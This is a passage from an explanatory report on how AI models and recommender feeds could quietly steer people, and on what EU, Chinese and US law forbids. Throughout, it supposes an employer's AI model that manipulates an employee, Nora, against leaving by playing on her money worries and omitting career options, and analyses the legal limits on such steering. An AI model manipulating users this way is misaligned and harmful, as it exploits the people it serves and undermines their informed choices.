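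Real users are unlikely to be as persistent as the test accounts. TikTok puts the "Not Interested" button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. In the Kuaishou data, only about 29 percent of users gave negative feedback on any video, though the average user watched 7,417. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), one person said she had to mark posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect of finishing one long video. Twelve said they had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations no longer suited them. Typing a request into Facebook's new control may be easier than finding a button, but it would take an outside test like the one on TikTok to show how much the control changes the feed and for how long.

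Controls also depend on users knowing what to ask for, and Nora wouldn't request nursing courses if she had stopped thinking of nursing. She could ask for careers she hadn't thought of, but that would help only if the assistant answered fully. Her employer decides how the assistant responds to such requests.

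## What does the law forbid?

Nora's employer has little reason to limit its own steering, so she might look to the law for protection. An employer that forbade its staff to resign would lose in court in the European Union, China or the United States. It is less clear what legal protection she has against an assistant that doesn't forbid resigning but never mentions it. Many of the relevant rules protect consumers or users of public platforms, and Nora is neither when she talks to her employer's assistant.

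### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of artificial intelligence. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Regulators can fine a company that breaks a ban up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), national authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

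Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, is the ban closest to Nora's case. Germany's regulator breaks it into four conditions in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, all of which must be met:

- Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

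Nora's employer clearly meets the first condition. Early drafts of the second were much narrower and mentioned only "subliminal techniques". *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) warned that courts might read this as covering only things people can't perceive, such as an inaudible sound that keeps a truck driver on the road too long. That reading would have excluded nudges, rankings and recommendations. One of the paper's examples is a fully readable message that Uber showed to drivers who were about to stop work, telling them how few dollars they were from an arbitrary earnings target.

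The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters if Nora's assistant learned from staff ratings to talk people out of leaving. The word "purposefully" leaves some room to argue that intent is required, though an effect without an aim is enough to meet the third condition.

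Mentioning business failures late at night, when Nora is worried about money, could well count as a manipulative technique. Listing internal vacancies first probably wouldn't. It is less clear whether not mentioning nursing would count, because an omission can deceive, but no adviser can mention every career.

To meet the third condition, the technique must appreciably impair Nora's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. A regulator would therefore need to know what she would have done with a different assistant. Comparing the two assistants' advice over many conversations could show that it differs, but not how Nora would have reacted to the difference. A written instruction to keep staff from leaving would help to prove the employer's aim, but it would not prove that the assistant changed her decision.

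### Would slow narrowing count?

The draft ban that Bermúdez and colleagues studied covered only physical or psychological harm. The final Act requires "significant harm" of any kind, so lost earnings could count. Its preamble refers to harms that "may be accumulated over time". A preamble isn't binding, but judges can use it to interpret the law. The ban could therefore cover years of small nudges, even if no single nudge did much harm.

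In practice, most slow narrowing would probably fall outside the ban. If Nora stays in a decent job she likes, a court may not accept that she has suffered significant harm. Her case would be stronger if the assistant had played on her fears until her biology qualification expired, and she could show that she had lost a much better-paid career as a result. The preamble says that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves. A second ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, covers those that come from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and ordinary worries about money are unlikely to be enough.

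The European Commission's guidelines on these bans are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Under the guidelines, a company that supplies a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, and businesses that use the chatbot should not bypass them. Both the developer of Nora's assistant and her employer could therefore be responsible for what it does. Research into how people respond to deceptive AI is exempt. So are systems used only for national security, which leaves a government some room to steer people, but the Act would apply if the government also used the system for civilian purposes.

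The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so Nora's employer could not have the assistant listen for anxiety in her voice but could probably have it look for anxiety in her typed questions.

Further duties apply to AI used to recruit or manage staff. For example, employers must tell workers that they will be subject to it. It is unclear whether these duties would cover an assistant that suggests careers. The EU revised the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties until December 2027, so the question is not yet urgent. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the same revision expanded the restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes. The revision did not add a ban on slow or hidden steering.

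### What must online platforms do?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It covers online platforms, which store information from users and spread it to the public. The table lists the duties most relevant to steering.

| Duty | Limit |
|---|---|
| Don't design an interface that deceives or manipulates users | Excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law |
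| Explain the main criteria behind recommendations and any ways to change them | Need not explain why a particular user saw a particular item |
| Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Give reasons for restricting a post's visibility | Applies only if the platform considers the post illegal or against its rules |
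| Give approved researchers access to data | Applies only to the largest services, for research on risks to society |

LinkedIn is large enough for all these duties to apply. If Nora looked for work there, she could switch to recommendations that don't use a profile of her. But switching might not undo earlier steering, just as turning off X's algorithm did not move users' opinions back.

Access to data could help researchers measure steering, especially if it includes the results of a company's own experiments. The Commission has enforced a related duty to let researchers study public data. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers, failing to keep a proper public record of its advertisements, and misleading users with blue check marks that anyone could buy.

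None of these duties applies to the assistant at Nora's workplace, because it answers staff privately and does not spread information to the public.

### Danny Mekić's case against X

The duty to give reasons has already helped one user whose account X had restricted without telling him. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, posted criticism of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. X's automated system wrongly connected the post with child abuse and made his account harder to find in searches. X lifted the restriction in January 2024.

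Mekić won two cases against X at the Amsterdam District Court in July 2024. In one, the court found that X had broken its contract with him as a paying subscriber and violated the DSA by failing to give him proper reasons for the restriction or a usable way to contact the company. The other concerned EU data-protection law. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, since he used X professionally, and ordered X to explain the decision.

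The court did not have to settle whether downranking is censorship, because the failure to explain it was unlawful either way. But the ruling is of limited use against steering. X had restricted Mekić's account because its system suspected him of breaking a rule. If a job site ranks a nursing course low because few people click on it, the DSA doesn't entitle the college to an explanation. The duty to explain also protects the person who posts something, not those who would have read it, so Nora has no right to know which courses a site has hidden from her.

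### Addictive feeds

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to society. On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok under this duty (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos and can put people into "autopilot mode". A fine could reach 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance's 2025 turnover reached $186 billion, the most it reportedly hoped for. TikTok called the finding false and said it would fight it.

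In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. It criticised their infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

A third case comes closer to narrowing. On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which watching one kind of video brings more of the same. Researchers have modelled this feedback loop in simulations, and the Commission now treats it as a legal risk. But the Commission is concerned about mental health, particularly when people see endless videos about sadness or body image, so it would be unlikely to target a feed that gradually replaced nursing with insurance.

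All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether they have broken the law.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. It is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

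The proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every business that deals with consumers online. It would also ban ten specific tricks in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating people into scrolling for longer, even if they bought nothing. The proposal also recognises that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable, but the misfortune or circumstance must be serious enough to impair the person's judgement.

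Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding articles. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves the work to users. The Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred that users opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal works for a digital rights group that campaigns for stricter rules, but the research on defaults supports her on this point. Having the features off by default would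 probably protect far more people than an off switch they have to find.

The proposal would give Nora little protection at work, because it covers businesses dealing with consumers and her employer isn't selling her anything. It could protect her if she used a commercial careers app.

### China's rules protect users and direct them

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They give users some rights that Americans lack and that Europeans have only on the largest platforms. A provider must let people turn off personalised recommendations, or offer an option that does not depend on their personal characteristics. Users can also delete the labels the system has attached to them. Providers must publish the basic principles of their algorithms and must not design them to cause addiction or excessive spending.

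The same rules also cover what providers must promote. Article 6 requires them to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", Chinese officials' terms for approved content. Under Article 11, they must feature such content in prominent places, including home screens, trending lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion. Together, these articles require companies to steer users towards content the government approves and ban them from steering users for their own ends.

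Turning off personalisation would not necessarily remove the official content, because a provider can show everyone the same home screen without using their data. For example, if the government wanted fewer people to leave their jobs in a downturn, a careers app could fill its home page with stories about loyal employees, and users who had turned off personalisation would still see them.

The rules apply to internet information services, so an assistant available only to one company's staff may fall outside them. The maximum fine under these rules is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is small for a large company, but regulators can also order a service to stop posting new information.

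### American law on leaving and on ranking

The United States has no general federal law on recommender systems or manipulative AI. Its main protection is consumer law, under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. A separate law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, get consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

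The FTC used both laws against Amazon in June 2023. It accused the company of signing people up for Prime, its paid membership, without their consent, and of deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the complaint, customers had to get through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel online.

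Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The FTC had tried to set a broader rule on easy cancellation, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step.

The Amazon case concerned obstacles facing people who already wanted to leave. Nora's assistant creates no such obstacles, and it keeps her as a user only as long as she doesn't think of leaving.

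A law requiring companies to rank things differently could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided by the Supreme Court in July 2024, concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or downrank posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the services the laws might affect. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state cannot override those choices just to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

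The majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A platform that deliberately favours one viewpoint may therefore have stronger protection than one whose algorithm drifted toward that viewpoint by following clicks. This makes sense as a rule about speech, since the first platform is clearly expressing something, but it is an odd result for people worried about steering.

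A state that required job sites to give outside vacancies a fair share of the page could face a similar challenge, though American courts protect commercial speech less strongly than other speech. Rules against lying to customers or trapping them in subscriptions are more likely to survive a challenge.

### What could Nora's employer lawfully do?

The table applies the three systems to steps that Nora's employer or a public careers app might take. The answers are interpretations of the rules, and a court could disagree with some of them.

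| Step | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer forbids staff to resign | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The employer's assistant detects anxiety in Nora's voice and times its messages to match | Unlawful | Privacy law restricts it | Some states restrict it |
| A careers app secretly takes money to list one college first | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
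| A very large careers app won't let users turn off personalisation | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| The employer's assistant lists internal vacancies first | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The employer's assistant never brings up nursing, but answers accurately if asked | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

The steps the law allows are the ones most likely to stop Nora from thinking of an option without her noticing. Legislators have reasons to allow them. An employer has to be free to advertise its own vacancies, and no one could meet a general duty to mention every alternative. But as a result, the law does much more to protect Nora's freedom to leave than to keep her aware that she can.

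Other laws could still help Nora in some circumstances. According to the Commission's guidelines, a practice that the AI Act does not ban can still break data-protection or employment law. The assistant could also break equality law if it told women but not men about nursing, as Meta did according to a Dutch ruling on Facebook's job advertisements. In the EU, Nora could ask her employer for the personal data it holds about her, including what the assistant has recorded. She might learn that the assistant had labelled her as likely to leave, but her request would not cover the general instructions her employer gave it, because those are not her personal data.

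### Do the rules change what companies do?

Amazon Prime offers some of the clearest evidence that regulators can get companies to make subscriptions easier to cancel. In July 2022, after talks with the European Commission and national consumer authorities, Amazon agreed to let European customers cancel in two clicks. The FTC's complaint a year later described a six-click process in the United States, which Amazon had simplified only shortly before the agency sued. Amazon sold a similar membership in both places, and it made cancelling easier first where regulators had pressed it first. This is one company's behaviour, but anyone could check the change.

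Harm from a feed is harder for regulators to measure than the number of clicks, and companies assess much of it themselves. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that because the Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on platforms' own risk reports, enforcement is slow and regulators have to prove that a company has failed. She cites research by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, which found that risks to children on TikTok increased between 2023 and 2025 despite greater scrutiny. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and points to its safety rules and user controls. The research can't show what would have happened without the DSA.

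A fraud case suggests that writing risk reports can become routine. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. The Commission reached its preliminary view more than two and a half years after opening the investigation in April 2024.

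Older consumer law has had similar trouble. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that it often already prohibits deceptive design, yet such designs kept spreading because regulators had to prove each one unfair. The proposed list of ten banned tricks is meant to avoid this problem. In November 2024, more than two years after China's rules on algorithms took effect, the country's internet regulator launched a new campaign against feeds that trap users in narrow content. The rules had apparently not put an end to such feeds, though officials were still trying to enforce them.

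A rule that only requires disclosure may not protect people much, even if companies fully comply. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The experiments on shopping and writing found that labels and warnings did little to reduce a chatbot's influence, even though the warnings included more information than this rule requires. Nora already knows that her assistant is an AI system, and the rule does not require her employer to tell her what the assistant was instructed to do.
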